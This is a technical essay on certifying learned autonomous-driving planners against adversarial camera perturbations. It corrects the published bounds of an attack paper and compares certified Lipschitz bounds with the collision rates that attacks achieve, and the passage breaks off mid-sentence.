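Many planners combine several predictions into each score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, describe the design that the GTRS planners attacked by Bouzidi and colleagues build on. Its score for a candidate is

w₁ log S_im + w₂ log S_NC + w₃ log S_DAC + w₄ log(5S_TTC + 2S_C + 5S_EP).

S_im measures similarity to human driving. The other terms predict whether the trajectory avoids causing a collision (NC), stays in the drivable area (DAC), keeps a safe time to collision (TTC), is comfortable (C) and makes progress (EP).

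Each S comes from a raw network output z. If S is the sigmoid of z, which is the usual choice with the training loss that Li and colleagues use, then log S changes by at most 1 per unit of z, even though the logarithm's slope grows without limit as S approaches zero. The last logarithm also changes by at most 1 if all three of its raw outputs move by at most one unit. S_im comes from a softmax over all candidates, and its shared denominator cancels when we subtract one candidate's score from another's.

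If every raw output has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_h, the gap between two candidates has a constant of at most 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) · L_h. The weights that Li and colleagues found by search typically add up to between 1.2 and 12.1. Doubling all the weights doubles both this bound and the margins, so only the weights' proportions affect the certificate.

L_h is the hard constant to bound. In Hydra-MDP, each candidate trajectory enters a transformer as a query that attends to the image features. The attention weights and the features they average both depend on the image, even though the query doesn't, so a finite bound requires a limit on the size of the features, as with self-attention.

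### Shortlists and generated candidates

Planners with long lists of candidate trajectories often score them in stages. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describes DriveSuprim, a planner that cuts 8,192 candidates to 256 before a second decoder compares them. Sun and colleagues cut their 262,144 combinations to 400 for the last stage.

A certificate for such a planner needs two conditions. First, the final winner must stay on the shortlist. With 256 places, it stays if r is less than its first-stage margin over the candidate ranked 257th, divided by twice the first-stage head constant. Second, the winner must beat every candidate that might enter the shortlist after the perturbation, so we must also compute second-stage scores for those candidates.

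The list of candidate trajectories may also depend on the image. The full planner in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* adds 100 trajectories that a diffusion decoder generates from the features of the current scene, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues assume a fixed list. A change in the features affects a generated candidate's score both directly and by moving the trajectory. If the score changes by at most s_Z per unit of feature change and s_τ per unit of trajectory change, and the trajectory moves by at most L_G · r, then the head constant for that candidate is s_Z + s_τ · L_G. Even if the planner selects the same generated candidate, the car's path can still move by up to L_G · r.

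### Refinement in several steps

A diffusion decoder starts with a noisy trajectory and removes the noise in K steps. In each step, a network uses the features and the current trajectory to estimate either the noise or the clean trajectory, and a fixed formula combines this estimate with the current trajectory.

Run the decoder twice from the same noisy start, once with the original features and once with the changed ones. Let D_k be the distance between the two trajectories when k steps remain, so D_K = 0. During a step, the runs can drift apart because their features differ and because their trajectories already differ. If A_k limits the step's sensitivity to the trajectory and B_k its sensitivity to the features, then

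D_{k−1} ≤ A_k · D_k + B_k · r.

For two steps, D₂ = 0, so the first step gives D₁ ≤ B₂ · r. The second gives

D₀ ≤ A₁ · D₁ + B₁ · r ≤ (B₁ + A₁B₂) · r.

A third step would add A₁A₂B₃ to the bracket. The same recurrence is useful for other comparisons between two runs that start from the same noise. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) uses it to bound the error that results when a network isn't given the noise level of its input.

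Bouzidi and colleagues derive this bound for a method called DDPM, in which the network estimates the noise. If its estimate has constants L_τ with respect to the trajectory and L_ε with respect to the features, their coefficients are

A_k = 1/√α_k + (1 − α_k)L_τ / √(α_k(1 − ᾱ_k)) and B_k = (1 − α_k)L_ε / √(α_k(1 − ᾱ_k)).

Here α_k is a number below 1 that sets the amount of noise for step k, and ᾱ_k is the product of α₁ through α_k. The derivation is correct, but DiffusionDrive, the main planner it is applied to, works differently.

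DiffusionDrive starts from 20 anchors, which are typical trajectories found by clustering recorded drives. It adds a little noise to each one and refines them all in two steps of a method called DDIM. The network estimates the clean trajectory, and the second step's estimate is the final result. Suppose the estimate moves by at most L_Z per unit of feature change and L_τ per unit of trajectory change. In the first step, the DDIM formula multiplies the estimate by a number d between 0 and 1, so D₁ ≤ d · L_Z · r. The second step gives

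D₀ ≤ L_Z · r + L_τ · D₁ ≤ L_Z(1 + d · L_τ) · r.

With L_Z = 2, L_τ = 1.5 and d = 0.5, D₁ is at most r and D₀ at most 3.5r.

L_τ may be hard to keep small in practice. The network predicts an offset from its input trajectory, so a shift in the input carries over to the output, in addition to any change in the offset. The network also reads the feature map at the trajectory's coordinates, so shifting the trajectory changes which cells it reads. Where neighbouring cells differ sharply, the estimate can change a lot.

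After refinement, DiffusionDrive follows the trajectory with the highest score, so a certificate must also show that the same anchor still scores highest. The final scores depend on the features and on the trajectories entering the last step. If the scores' sensitivity to each is 1, a score changes by at most r + D₁. In the example this is 2r, so the head constant is 2. With a margin of 0.4 and r below 0.1, the same anchor still scores highest and its trajectory moves by less than 0.35 metres.

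The guarantee holds for one draw of the initial noise. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *DiffusionDriveV2* that the DDIM steps are deterministic when the planner is driving, but the noise around the anchors is still random. Bouzidi and colleagues fixed the random seed in their tests. A car that draws new noise for every frame needs a certificate that covers every possible draw, because the margin can differ between draws.

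More steps make the bound larger. The generator in the GTRS planner takes 100 steps. If every A_k were 1.1, the effect of the features in the first step would grow by a factor of 1.1⁹⁹, or about 12,500, by the end. Liao and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive scores 87.9 on a driving benchmark with one step and 88.1 with two. Using one step reduces the bound from L_Z(1 + d · L_τ) · r to L_Z · r and lowers the driving score by only 0.2 points.

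### Correcting the results in "Off the Rails"

In the table, m_min is the smallest margin between the chosen candidate and any dangerous one.

| Result | Published claim | What the assumptions support |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | The trajectory deviation is at most the unrolled sum | Correct for DDPM with the same noise in both runs |
| Corollary 1 | The deviation grows exponentially with the number of steps | The bound can grow exponentially, but the deviation need not |
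| Theorem 2 | A feature change above m / (2L_φ) is sufficient for a switch | A change of at least m / (2L_φ) is necessary |
| Corollary 2 | The pixel budget needed for a switch is at most m_min / (2L_φL_E) | A switch to a dangerous candidate needs at least this budget |
| Theorem 3, diffusion | The planner's deviation is at most the encoder bound times the Theorem 1 factor | Correct only while the same anchor wins |
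| Theorem 3, fixed list | A similar product holds, using the margins and distances of dangerous candidates | Correct if the margins and distances cover all candidates |

The proof of Theorem 2 incorrectly uses an upper bound as a lower bound. Lipschitz continuity implies that a dangerous candidate's score rises by at most L_φ · r. Bouzidi and colleagues assume that it rises by at least this much, and that the chosen candidate's score falls by at least as much.

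Two scoring heads can have the same threshold but tolerate different changes in their features. Suppose each has a single feature z, a head constant of 2 and a margin of 0.4, so the threshold is 0.1 for both. In the first, the scores are 2z and −2z, and z is 0.1. Lowering z by 0.1 makes the scores equal, and any further decrease switches the choice. In the second, the scores are 2z + 0.4 and 2z. They always differ by 0.4, so no change in z can switch the choice.

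A simple example also shows that the published version can't be right. A score that moves by at most 2 per unit of feature change also moves by at most 20, so 20 is a valid Lipschitz bound too. If exceeding the threshold were enough to cause a switch, we could make the planner more vulnerable just by using a looser bound.

To prove that the chosen trajectory can switch, one needs an example or a lower bound on how much the score gap changes. For a linear head, a feature change of m_v / G_v in the direction that closes the gap fastest makes the two scores equal. An image within the budget that produces this feature change must still be found, and a third candidate may win when the first two are tied.

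The same error reverses the meaning of Corollary 2. With a margin of 0.4, a head constant of 2 and an encoder constant of 1,000, the formula gives a pixel budget of 0.0001, about a fortieth of one step on the 255-step scale. The calculation guarantees safety for changes below that budget but does not show whether larger changes are safe. The published version instead implies that a change too small for the camera to record is enough to make the planner choose a dangerous trajectory.

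The corrected corollary is useful because its limit on the feature change depends only on the margins over dangerous candidates. Below that limit, the original choice still outscores every dangerous candidate, so the planner may switch trajectories but won't select a dangerous one. Suppose the closest competitor is a harmless near-copy with a margin of 0.01, and the closest dangerous candidate has a margin of 0.4. The limit on the feature change is 0.0025 for keeping the same candidate but 0.1 for avoiding danger. This advantage disappears if a trajectory that narrowly violates the safety limit scores almost as well as the chosen one, which is more likely with thousands of candidates.

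### A growing bound with a constant deviation

For Corollary 1, suppose each set of features has exactly one correct trajectory and the DDPM decoder's network estimates the noise perfectly. The last step then outputs the correct trajectory, whatever happened in the earlier steps. If the changed features move the correct trajectory by 1 metre, the output moves by exactly 1 metre, however many steps there are.

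However, the bound keeps growing with the number of steps. With α = 0.9 and the exact sensitivities at every step, it is 2.1 metres for two steps, 5.7 for five and 14.3 for ten. It grows because it adds the size of every effect regardless of direction, even though the DDPM formula subtracts the estimated noise, which pulls the two runs back together.

*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) offers a way to reduce this loss. It compares an exact sampler with an approximate one and uses a single Lipschitz constant for each complete update instead of bounding its parts separately. For the ideal decoder, the last update has a constant of 0 with respect to the trajectory, so the bound is exactly 1 metre. A real decoder won't cancel earlier differences completely, but the constant of a complete update cannot exceed the sum of the bounds on its parts.

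### Distances between candidates

For a fixed list of candidate trajectories, Bouzidi and colleagues divide the largest distance from the chosen trajectory to a dangerous one by the smallest feature change that could cause a dangerous switch. They multiply the result by L_E · ε, which bounds the feature change, to get a bound on the deviation. This bound can fail because a switch to a harmless candidate also moves the trajectory. Suppose the head constant is 2, a harmless candidate lies 1 metre away with a margin of 0.01, and a dangerous one lies 4 metres away with a margin of 0.4. The harmless switch requires a feature change of at least 0.01 / (2 × 2) = 0.0025, and the dangerous switch requires at least 0.4 / (2 × 2) = 0.1. A feature change of 0.003 may therefore cause the harmless switch and move the trajectory by 1 metre, but the formula gives a bound of only 4 × 0.003 / 0.1 = 0.12 metres.

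If the distances and margins cover all candidates, the formula is valid but loose. It now gives 4 × 0.003 / 0.0025 = 4.8 metres, which is farther than any candidate on the list. We can get a tighter bound by checking which candidates could replace the original choice. A candidate can do so only if its margin is at most 2 · L_φ · r, which is 0.012 here. Only the harmless candidate has a margin that small, so the deviation is at most 1 metre. This check also gives a short list of possible trajectories to check for safety.

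The decoder's amplification factor is measured in metres per unit of feature change, so its value depends on the arbitrary scale of the features. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that the factor does not fall below 1 and that nothing in the planner therefore dampens a perturbation, but comparing the factor with 1 has no meaning. Only the product of this factor and the encoder's Lipschitz constant relates a change in pixels to a change in the trajectory in metres.

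### What the bounds are good for

We can still use the corrected inequalities to decide what to change. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest constraining the encoder's constant, using fewer refinement steps, training for larger margins, and checking the chosen trajectory with a program that isn't learned. The first three improve the guarantee as long as they don't make another quantity worse. For instance, halving all the scores halves both the head constant and the margins, so the certified radius stays the same.

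The work of Zou and colleagues suggests another target, the number of dangerous candidates. In each training scene, DiffusionDrive learns to refine only the anchor closest to the human driver's trajectory. Its other anchors can therefore lead to trajectories that collide, and the scoring part has to reject them. Zou and colleagues use reinforcement learning to improve the trajectories from all anchors. If fewer candidates are dangerous, fewer margins matter for safety, though a certificate still has to establish which candidates are dangerous in each scene.

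### Bounding the whole model at once

Multiplying an encoder bound by a decoder bound gives a loose result for the same reason that multiplying layer norms does. Both assume that each stage's largest output changes are in the directions to which the next stage is most sensitive. A bound computed directly on the whole model doesn't need this assumption.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and the encoder multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.3. The first feature might represent overall brightness and the second a faint lane edge. Brightness affects the scores of the two best candidate trajectories almost equally, so the gap between those scores changes by only 0.01 per unit of the first feature, compared with 2 per unit of the second.

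| Method | Constant for the gap | Largest change at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder constant × gap constant | 10.0 × 2.0 = 20 | 0.63 |
| Whole model | 10 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7 | 0.022 |

With a margin of 0.4, the product doesn't prove that the choice stays the same, but the bound on the whole model does so easily.

In this example, keeping a separate range for each feature would work just as well. The first feature can move by 0.31 and the second by 0.0094, so the gap can change by at most 0.01 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.0094, which is again 0.022. A single Euclidean limit on the feature change does not show which feature moved. Ranges can also be loose, because they allow combinations of feature values that no image produces.

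To bound a gap through the whole model, we can add a final layer that subtracts one score from the other, giving a network with a single output. The Jacobian bound from the previous section then follows one row of slopes backwards through the network instead of one row for every feature. But the calculation has to cover each relevant competitor, and there may be thousands. It also has to pass through the entire encoder, which is usually too large for the tighter methods. Multiplying separate encoder and decoder bounds requires only one encoder bound, which remains valid when someone replaces the decoder.

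As with the encoder alone, tightening the Lipschitz bound doesn't always help. If ε times the sum of the gap's absolute slopes at the recorded image is greater than the margin, no valid Lipschitz bound can certify the choice at that budget.

### A safety check after the scoring head

The planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked execute the highest-scored trajectory without further checks. A program with fixed rules could reject trajectories that leave the road, come too close to another vehicle or require impossible steering. Safety would then depend less on the scoring head's margin.

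If the candidate list is fixed, engineers can do part of this check before the car drives by testing every trajectory on the list for feasible steering and acceleration. Generated or refined trajectories need that test while the car is driving. The collision check always has to happen during the drive because it depends on where the other vehicles are at that moment.

If a rule-based check takes object positions from the same camera encoder that feeds the scoring head, a perturbation could cause errors in both. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary perception errors also affect rule-based selection. When they added it to the scoring planner VADv2, using positions predicted by the network, the benchmark score rose only from 79.7 to 79.9, and the collision component fell from 97.1 to 97.0.

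If the perturbation affects only the cameras, the check can avoid this dependence by using positions from radar or lidar. It can then reject a dangerous trajectory however far the camera features have moved, so the safety claim requires a bound on the radar or lidar error instead of a Lipschitz bound on the encoder.

The check also needs some slack. *Neural Differential Flatness with Learned Inverse Mappings for Feasible Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives the condition for a planner that uses a learned vehicle model. A trajectory that satisfies a constraint with slack γ still satisfies it after an error, as long as the error's size times the constraint's Lipschitz constant is less than γ. The distance between two objects changes by no more than the sum of the errors in their positions, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

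Suppose the rule requires 1 metre of clearance and the program calculates 2.5 metres, which leaves a slack of 1.5 metres. If the other vehicle's estimated position may be wrong by up to 1 metre and the car follows its planned path to within 0.3 metres, the combined error is at most 1.3 metres, so the real clearance is still above 1 metre. This calculation doesn't cover a vehicle that the sensors miss entirely, because that vehicle has no estimated position.

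The planner also needs a fallback, such as controlled braking, for when the check rejects every candidate. An attacker who can no longer cause a collision directly might still push all the safe candidates off the shortlist and make the car brake needlessly. Whether braking is safe depends on the traffic behind the car.

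## Comparing the bound with what attacks achieve

For one frame and one perturbation budget, let T be the largest change in the driving output that any allowed perturbation can cause. A certified bound U is never smaller than T, and the largest change that an attack finds, A, is never larger. So

A ≤ T ≤ U.

If U is 10 degrees of steering and A is 2 degrees, the worst case lies between them. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, a tighter bound might prove the model safe, or a better attack might prove it unsafe. To know which to try first, we have to measure the gap between U and A and find out what causes it.

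### Measuring the gap

The inequality holds only if U and A describe the same model, frames, perturbations and output.

The model must have the same weights, preprocessing, arithmetic and random seed when the bound is calculated and when the attack is run. Bouzidi and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one family of planners had almost no effect on another, so the failure of an attack computed for a different model is very weak evidence of safety. They also give two input sizes for the GTRS planners, 256 by 1,024 pixels in one place and 512 by 2,048 in another. The larger input has four times as many values, which doubles the factor for converting between norms from 887 to 1,774.

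The bound and the attack must also use the same set of allowed images. If the attack changes only the raw front frame while the bound covers changes to the whole panorama, U is still valid for the attack, but part of the gap comes from perturbations the attacker was not allowed to try.

For a steering network, the output quantity can be the change in steering angle. For a planner that picks from a list of candidate trajectories, the reduction in the score gap between the chosen candidate and a dangerous one is more informative than the change in trajectory. An attack that reduces this gap from 0.4 to 0.1 removes three quarters of the margin, but the planner still chooses the same trajectory.

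We should choose the frames before running either calculation, then record U, A and the tolerance for each one. A frame is certified if U is within the tolerance and broken if A exceeds it. Otherwise it is undecided. If A exceeds U, there is an error in the bound, in the attack or in how we matched them.

These counts vary greatly between networks. PRIMA, a verification program from 2021, computes ranges for small groups of neurons jointly, which rules out some combinations of values that separate ranges would allow. Its developers tested it on the first 1,000 images of a set of handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained five-layer network classified 960 correctly. Of these, PRIMA certified 510, attacks broke 118, and 332 remained undecided. For a larger network trained to be easy to certify, with a budget more than ten times as large, PRIMA certified 775 images, attacks broke 139, and 15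 remained undecided.

### Steering angles with both numbers

PRIMA's developers also measured the gap for a driving model. They trained a PilotNet model with about 107,000 neurons on attacked images, then bounded its steering angle on every twentieth frame of a test drive, about 100 frames in all. Every pixel value could change by up to 1/255 or 2/255. The table gives the mean absolute steering error. GPUPoly is a faster verifier that treats each neuron separately.

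| | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed frames | 7.37° | 7.37° |
| Worst error found by attack | 9.41° | 11.46° |
| Worst error allowed by PRIMA's bound | 10.17° | 17.05° |
| Worst error allowed by GPUPoly's bound | 10.35° | 18.35° |
| Time per frame, PRIMA | 154 s | 240 s |
| Time per frame, GPUPoly | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |

Every figure includes the error on unperturbed frames, so we should subtract that error before comparing the bound with the attack. At 1/255, the attack adds 2.04 degrees and PRIMA's bound allows 2.80, a ratio of 1.4. At 2/255, the attack adds 4.09 degrees and the bound allows 9.68, a ratio of 2.4. The effect of the attack doubled with the budget, but the certified increase grew by a factor of 3.5, probably because more neurons can be either on or off in a larger region. PRIMA took about a hundred times as long as GPUPoly and narrowed the gap between bound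 and attack by about a fifth.

The attack results also limit how tight a Lipschitz bound can be here. Because the average increase is 2.04 degrees at a budget of 1/255, any constant that covers all these frames at that budget must be at least 2.04 × 255, or about 520 degrees per unit of pixel value. Used alone, a constant that large can certify a tolerance of half a degree only for changes of up to about a quarter of one pixel step.

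The next table lists these results with two from earlier sections. The ratio is U/A where the researchers measured output changes, and the attacked radius divided by the certified radius where they measured perturbation sizes.

| Model | What the researchers compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| PilotNet trained on attacked images | Added steering error at 1/255 | 1.4 |
| The same network | Added steering error at 2/255 | 2.4 |
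| Convolutional digit classifier, interleaved twin networks | Change in one score at 2/255 | 2.9 |
| Small classifier with ordinary training, global Lipschitz bound | Median Euclidean radius | 81 |

The only ratio above 3 comes from a global Lipschitz constant on a network not trained for certification. However, the ratios can't be used to rank the methods, because the networks, budgets and attacks all differ.

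### Attacks on four planners

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS on about half of the 136 test drives in NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded city driving. The attacker knows the planner's weights and may change the front camera's image in each scene within the budget of 8/255. A simulator then runs the resulting trajectory and scores it from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, it depends on progress, time to collision, comfort and driving direction.

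The comparison covered several attack objectives, all with the same budget. One objective was to move the encoder's features as far as possible from their original values. Another was to push the planned trajectory towards unsafe driving, regardless of how the features changed.

| Planner | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, feature attack | Score lost, feature attack | Collisions, unsafe-driving attack | Score lost, unsafe-driving attack |
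|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | none | 38.4% | 60% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 20% | 50.7% | 80% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 23% | 45.0% | 73% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 19% | 25.8% | 40% |

The attack aimed at unsafe driving reportedly succeeded 100 percent of the time on every planner and caused collisions in 25.8 to 50.7 percent of scenes. The paper's conclusion gives 60.4 percent as the upper end, but that is the share of scenes in which GTRS-DP left the drivable area. Three of the planners already collided in 8 to 11 percent of scenes without an attack, so the increase in collision rate is a better measure of the attack's effect. It ranges from 18 percentage points for GTRS-Dense to 39 for GTRS-DP.

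The effect of an attack also depended on the camera. In a smaller test on DiffusionDrive, attacking only the left or the right camera caused collisions in about 41 percent of scenes, close to the 44 percent for the front camera. For GTRS-DP, attacking the right camera raised the collision rate only from 15 to 19 percent, while attacking the front camera raised it to 54 percent. A safety claim limited to the front camera would therefore miss a serious weakness in DiffusionDrive.

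These experiments provide no U to compare with A, because Bouzidi and colleagues don't report measured values for the quantities their theory relies on: the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the sensitivity of the scoring head and the margins between candidates. They describe the encoder's constant as "typically very large", based on earlier work on other networks. They do report that perturbations of 8/255 moved trajectories by 2 to 5 metres. Any valid product of encoder and decoder constants for those frames must therefore be at least 2 / 0.0314, or about 64 metres per unit of pixel value, and at least about 159 for the frames that moved by 5 metres. We don't know how far above those values the computed bounds would be.

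### What counts as success

Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score under attack is lower than the score without it. A fall from 0.830 to 0.829 therefore counts as much as a fall to zero.

The feature attack's success rate is a poor guide to how often the car crashes. On DiffusionDrive, the attack had a success rate of 44 percent but left the average score and the collision rate unchanged. On GTRS-Dense, its success rate was 90 percent, yet the collision rate fell from 7.9 to 5.7 percent. The attack did lower the score on GTRS-Dense, mainly because the car left the road more often.

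Although the paper defines a "case" as a single scene, the published rates also suggest that each case is a whole drive. In the main experiment, every success rate is a multiple of 1/70, but the full test set has thousands of scenes. If each case is a drive, an attack can succeed in 100 percent of cases while leaving many scenes unaffected, as long as it slightly lowers the average score of every drive.

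A test with stickers on one drive fits this reading. Its collision rates are all multiples of 1/12, so it probably used 12 scenes, and every success rate is either 0 or 100 percent, as it must be with a single case. A patch of random colours had a 100 percent success rate on GTRS-Aug, although the planner's score fell by only 0.01 percent and the number of collisions did not change.

When Bouzidi and colleagues repeated the test on many drives, the random patch succeeded in 42 to 55 percent of cases and changed the average scores by at most half a percent. A harmless change makes the score slightly worse about half the time, so an attack that does nothing should have a success rate near 50 percent. The success rate can also be near 50 percent when an attack does real harm. On GTRS-Aug, the optimised patch succeeded in 51 percent of cases and the random one in 48 percent, but the optimised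 patch raised the collision rate from 2.6 to 9.1 percent.

The success rate also does not reflect a partial defence. Blurring the attacked images before DiffusionDrive processed them cut collisions from 44 to 27 percent and departures from the road from 26 to 8 percent, but the success rate stayed at 100 percent. The improvement in collisions may not last, because an attacker who knows about the blurring can include it in the search for an attack.

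Older work on steering had related problems. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on two networks that chose between left, straight and right. With no limit on the change to the image, the attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time on both networks. That result is nearly guaranteed, since an unlimited attacker can replace a picture of a left bend with a picture of a right one. The useful measure is the size of the change, which seemed to differ enormously between the networks. One needed a Euclidean change of 0.82, and the other 121.01.

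Chernikova and colleagues use images of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of 0.82 alters each value by slightly less than one step out of 255, which is too small to see. A change of 121.01 alters each value by 0.55, more than half the range from black to white. But they describe the altered images as very similar to the originals, only darker, and suggest that the second network is more robust because it is more complex. I would first check whether the larger change was measured on pixel values from 0 to 255, since it would then be only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

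For networks that output an angle, the reported measure is the squared error under attack divided by the squared error before it. The largest ratio was 69, so the error itself grew by a factor of 8.3. An original error of 0.1 degrees would grow to only 0.83 degrees.

When an attack is compared with a certificate, it should count as successful exactly when it violates the certified claim. If the certificate guarantees that no trajectory position moves by more than half a metre, an attack succeeds on a frame when at least one position moves farther than that. For collisions, we can count the scenes in which the car collides under attack but not without it, then, as a control, repeat the count with random noise of the same size.

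### Separating the causes of the gap

A large ratio of U to A can come from a loose Lipschitz constant, conversion between norms, feature changes that don't affect the decoder's output, or a weak attack. A toy model shows how these causes multiply.

The image has 100 pixel values, and each can change by up to 0.01. The encoder outputs two features. The first is three times the first pixel value, and the second equals the second pixel value. The decoder ignores the first feature and steers by 2 degrees per unit of the second feature. Suppose the product bound for the encoder is 6, twice its true Lipschitz constant of 3, and an attack finds 80 percent of the largest possible steering change.

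| Calculation | Steering change | Ratio to next row | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder constant × product bound × Euclidean budget: 2 × 6 × 0.1 | 1.2° | 2 | Loose constant |
| The same with the true encoder constant: 2 × 3 × 0.1 | 0.6° | 9.5 | Norm conversion |
| Decoder constant × largest possible feature change: 2 × 0.032 | 0.063° | 3.2 | Directions the decoder ignores |
| Largest possible steering change: 2 × 0.01 | 0.02° | 1.25 | Weak attack |
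| Change found by the attack | 0.016° | | |

The bound is 75 times larger than the attack result. Making the constant exact would only reduce the bound to 0.6 degrees, which is still above the half-degree tolerance. Avoiding the norm conversion while keeping the loose constant would reduce the bound to about 0.13 degrees, which is low enough for a certificate. It is therefore worth finding the cause of the gap before spending days on a tighter constant.

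We can't calculate the middle rows exactly for a real encoder, but we can change one step of the comparison at a time and see how far the ratio falls.

To check whether the Lipschitz constant itself is loose, one can compare its upper bound with the largest lower estimate from image pairs, Jacobian norms and searches for large feature changes. Using Euclidean distances throughout and stopping at the features isolates the constant. If the upper bound is 50 and the largest lower estimate is 40, an exact calculation could lower the bound by at most a factor of 1.25. If the lower estimate is 0.5, either the bound is loose or the search is poor.

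Splitting the set of perturbations into smaller pieces helps to tell these apart, because the largest bound over all the pieces still covers the whole set. If that bound is much lower than the original, the original was loose. Ghalan and colleagues did this with their blends of clear images and images in fog, at night or in low sun. With only four pieces at each camera position, the bound for one network in one driving condition was 1.07 times the steering tolerance, which is too large for a certificate. They settled on 16 pieces. A more elaborate bounding method took much longer to run and gained almost nothing.

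Their results also include refusals that were not caused by a loose bound. On a simulated city road, a network trained on all weather conditions kept its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier refused to certify it for either. The test drives used a single strength of fog or darkness for the whole road, while the claim being verified also covered strengths that changed from one camera position to the next. When Ghalan and colleagues searched for a strength at each of the 133 positions, they found combinations that pushed the average steering error to 1.18 times the tolerance for fog and 1.21 times for darkness, so no valid method could have certified either case.

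Comparing ranges neuron by neuron can show where in a network the bound becomes loose. *CAPM* (2024), which concerns convolutional networks with max-pooling, compares each neuron's predicted range with the range observed when many perturbed images pass through the network. The place to start tightening is the operation after which the predicted ranges become much wider than the observed ones. The observed ranges come from only a sample of perturbed images and may be too narrow, so this comparison tends to exaggerate the looseness.

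**Norm conversion.** Give both the bound and the attack a Euclidean budget, so that no conversion is necessary. In the toy model, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can put all of it into the second pixel and change the steering by 0.2 degrees. The bound is still 1.2 degrees, so the ratio of the bound to the true worst case falls from 60 to 6. The conversion was responsible for a factor of 10. (The table gives 9.5 because the exact split depends slightly on the order in which we remove the causes.)

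This test only diagnoses the problem. If the safety claim limits perturbations in the maximum norm, the remedy is a method that tracks the box of allowed pixel values directly.

Measuring the feature change and the output change under two attacks can show whether the decoder ignores some feature directions. One attack changes the features as much as it can, and the other changes the driving output as much as it can. If the first moves the features by 10 and the steering by 0.1 degrees, while the second moves the features by 2 and the steering by 3 degrees, the decoder is far more sensitive to some feature directions than to others. Bounding the whole model at once may then help.

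The planner experiments look like an example, since the feature attack did much less damage than the unsafe-driving attack. For DiffusionDrive, Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that its two refinement steps left the scoring head enough margin to recover from the corrupted features. But they do not report how far the features moved, and the search may have failed. At the unperturbed image, the distance from the original features is zero and has no useful gradient, so a search that starts exactly there may never move. All of DiffusionDrive's measured rates under the feature attack are almost identical to those without any attack, which is also what a stalled search would produce. Printing the final feature distance would show whether the search stalled.

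We can test whether an attack is too weak by running it with a budget ε so small that the model is almost linear. The largest change in a single output is then very close to ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which automatic differentiation computes directly. If the attack produces a much smaller change, there is an error in its code or settings.

Attack results at realistic budgets can be checked against each other, because a larger budget includes every perturbation in a smaller one. The worst-case collision rate therefore can't fall as the budget grows. In tests on GTRS-Aug, Bouzidi and colleagues found collisions in 54 percent of scenes at both 16/255 and 32/255, and concluded that the effect levels off at moderate budgets. But a longer search at only 8/255 reached 61 percent, so the planner's true worst case at the larger budgets is at least 61 percent. The plateau came from the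 limits of the search at those budgets.

In the same tests, collisions rose from 32 percent with 5 search steps to 61 percent with 50. The main experiments stopped at 20 steps.

Restricting the attacker gives another such check. On GTRS-DP, adding the same perturbation to every frame lowered the score by 75.6 percent, while computing a separate perturbation for each frame lowered it by 73.8 percent. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each frame can also use the shared one every time, so the separate searches missed perturbations at least as harmful as the shared one. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the planner's features, but an incomplete search is enough to explain it.

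The attack's objective must also match the claim being tested. The unsafe-driving attack combines several kinds of bad driving. Removing the part that encourages sudden braking raised the collision rate on GTRS-Dense from 49 to 57 percent, so the full attack is not the strongest available test of a claim about collisions.

Weather attacks can be weak in the same way if testers try only the most extreme setting. Ghalan and colleagues tested a network trained only in clear weather and found that low sun shifted the average steering by 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength, but by 1.87 times at 60 percent strength. The car left its lane in every test drive with low sun, but those drives were at full strength, so the larger shift at 60 percent does not explain the failures. The steering calculation uses images from fixed positions on the road and can miss errors that grow once the car has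 drifted away from those positions.

### What we may conclude

For a single frame, the bound and the attack can combine in four ways.

| Bound | Attack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Within the tolerance | Fails | The claim is true |
| Above the tolerance | Succeeds | The claim is false, and no tighter bound can rescue it |
| Above the tolerance | Fails | Undecided |
| Within the tolerance | Succeeds | There is an error in the bound, the attack or the settings |

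The undecided case includes bounds that are slightly too large and bounds that are vacuous, meaning that they allow every output the model could produce. If a steering network can only output angles between −25 and 25 degrees, its output can change by at most 50 degrees, so a bound of 400 degrees on the change rules out nothing. The product bound of about 6 × 10¹⁴ calculated earlier for a ResNet-18 would be vacuous for any perturbation that a camera could record. A vacuous bound, like any other bound above the tolerance, is not evidence of danger.

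When the bound is vacuous and attacks fail, we know only that certain searches, with a stated number of steps and starting points, found no harmful perturbation on certain frames. Confidence in the model should therefore depend on whether those searches pass the checks for weakness above, and the vacuous bound should not increase it.

If 300 independent random perturbations of a frame are all harmless, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of perturbations drawn in the same way are harmful. But an attacker doesn't draw at random and needs only one harmful perturbation, even a very rare one.

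After a successful attack, one can only reduce the budget, relax the tolerance or change the model. However, the result applies only to the attacker described in the claim. Bouzidi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the planner's weights and can alter the camera feed before it reaches the planner. Their printed-patch attacks, simulated by pasting the patch into recorded images, had smaller effects. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose to 13.6 percent under the patch attack, compared with 38.4 percent under the pixel attack.

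Success does not show that the encoder has a large Lipschitz constant. If an attack switches the planner to a candidate whose score was lower by m, the condition for keeping the same candidate cannot have held, so the encoder's constant L_E is at least

m / (2 · L_φ · ε),

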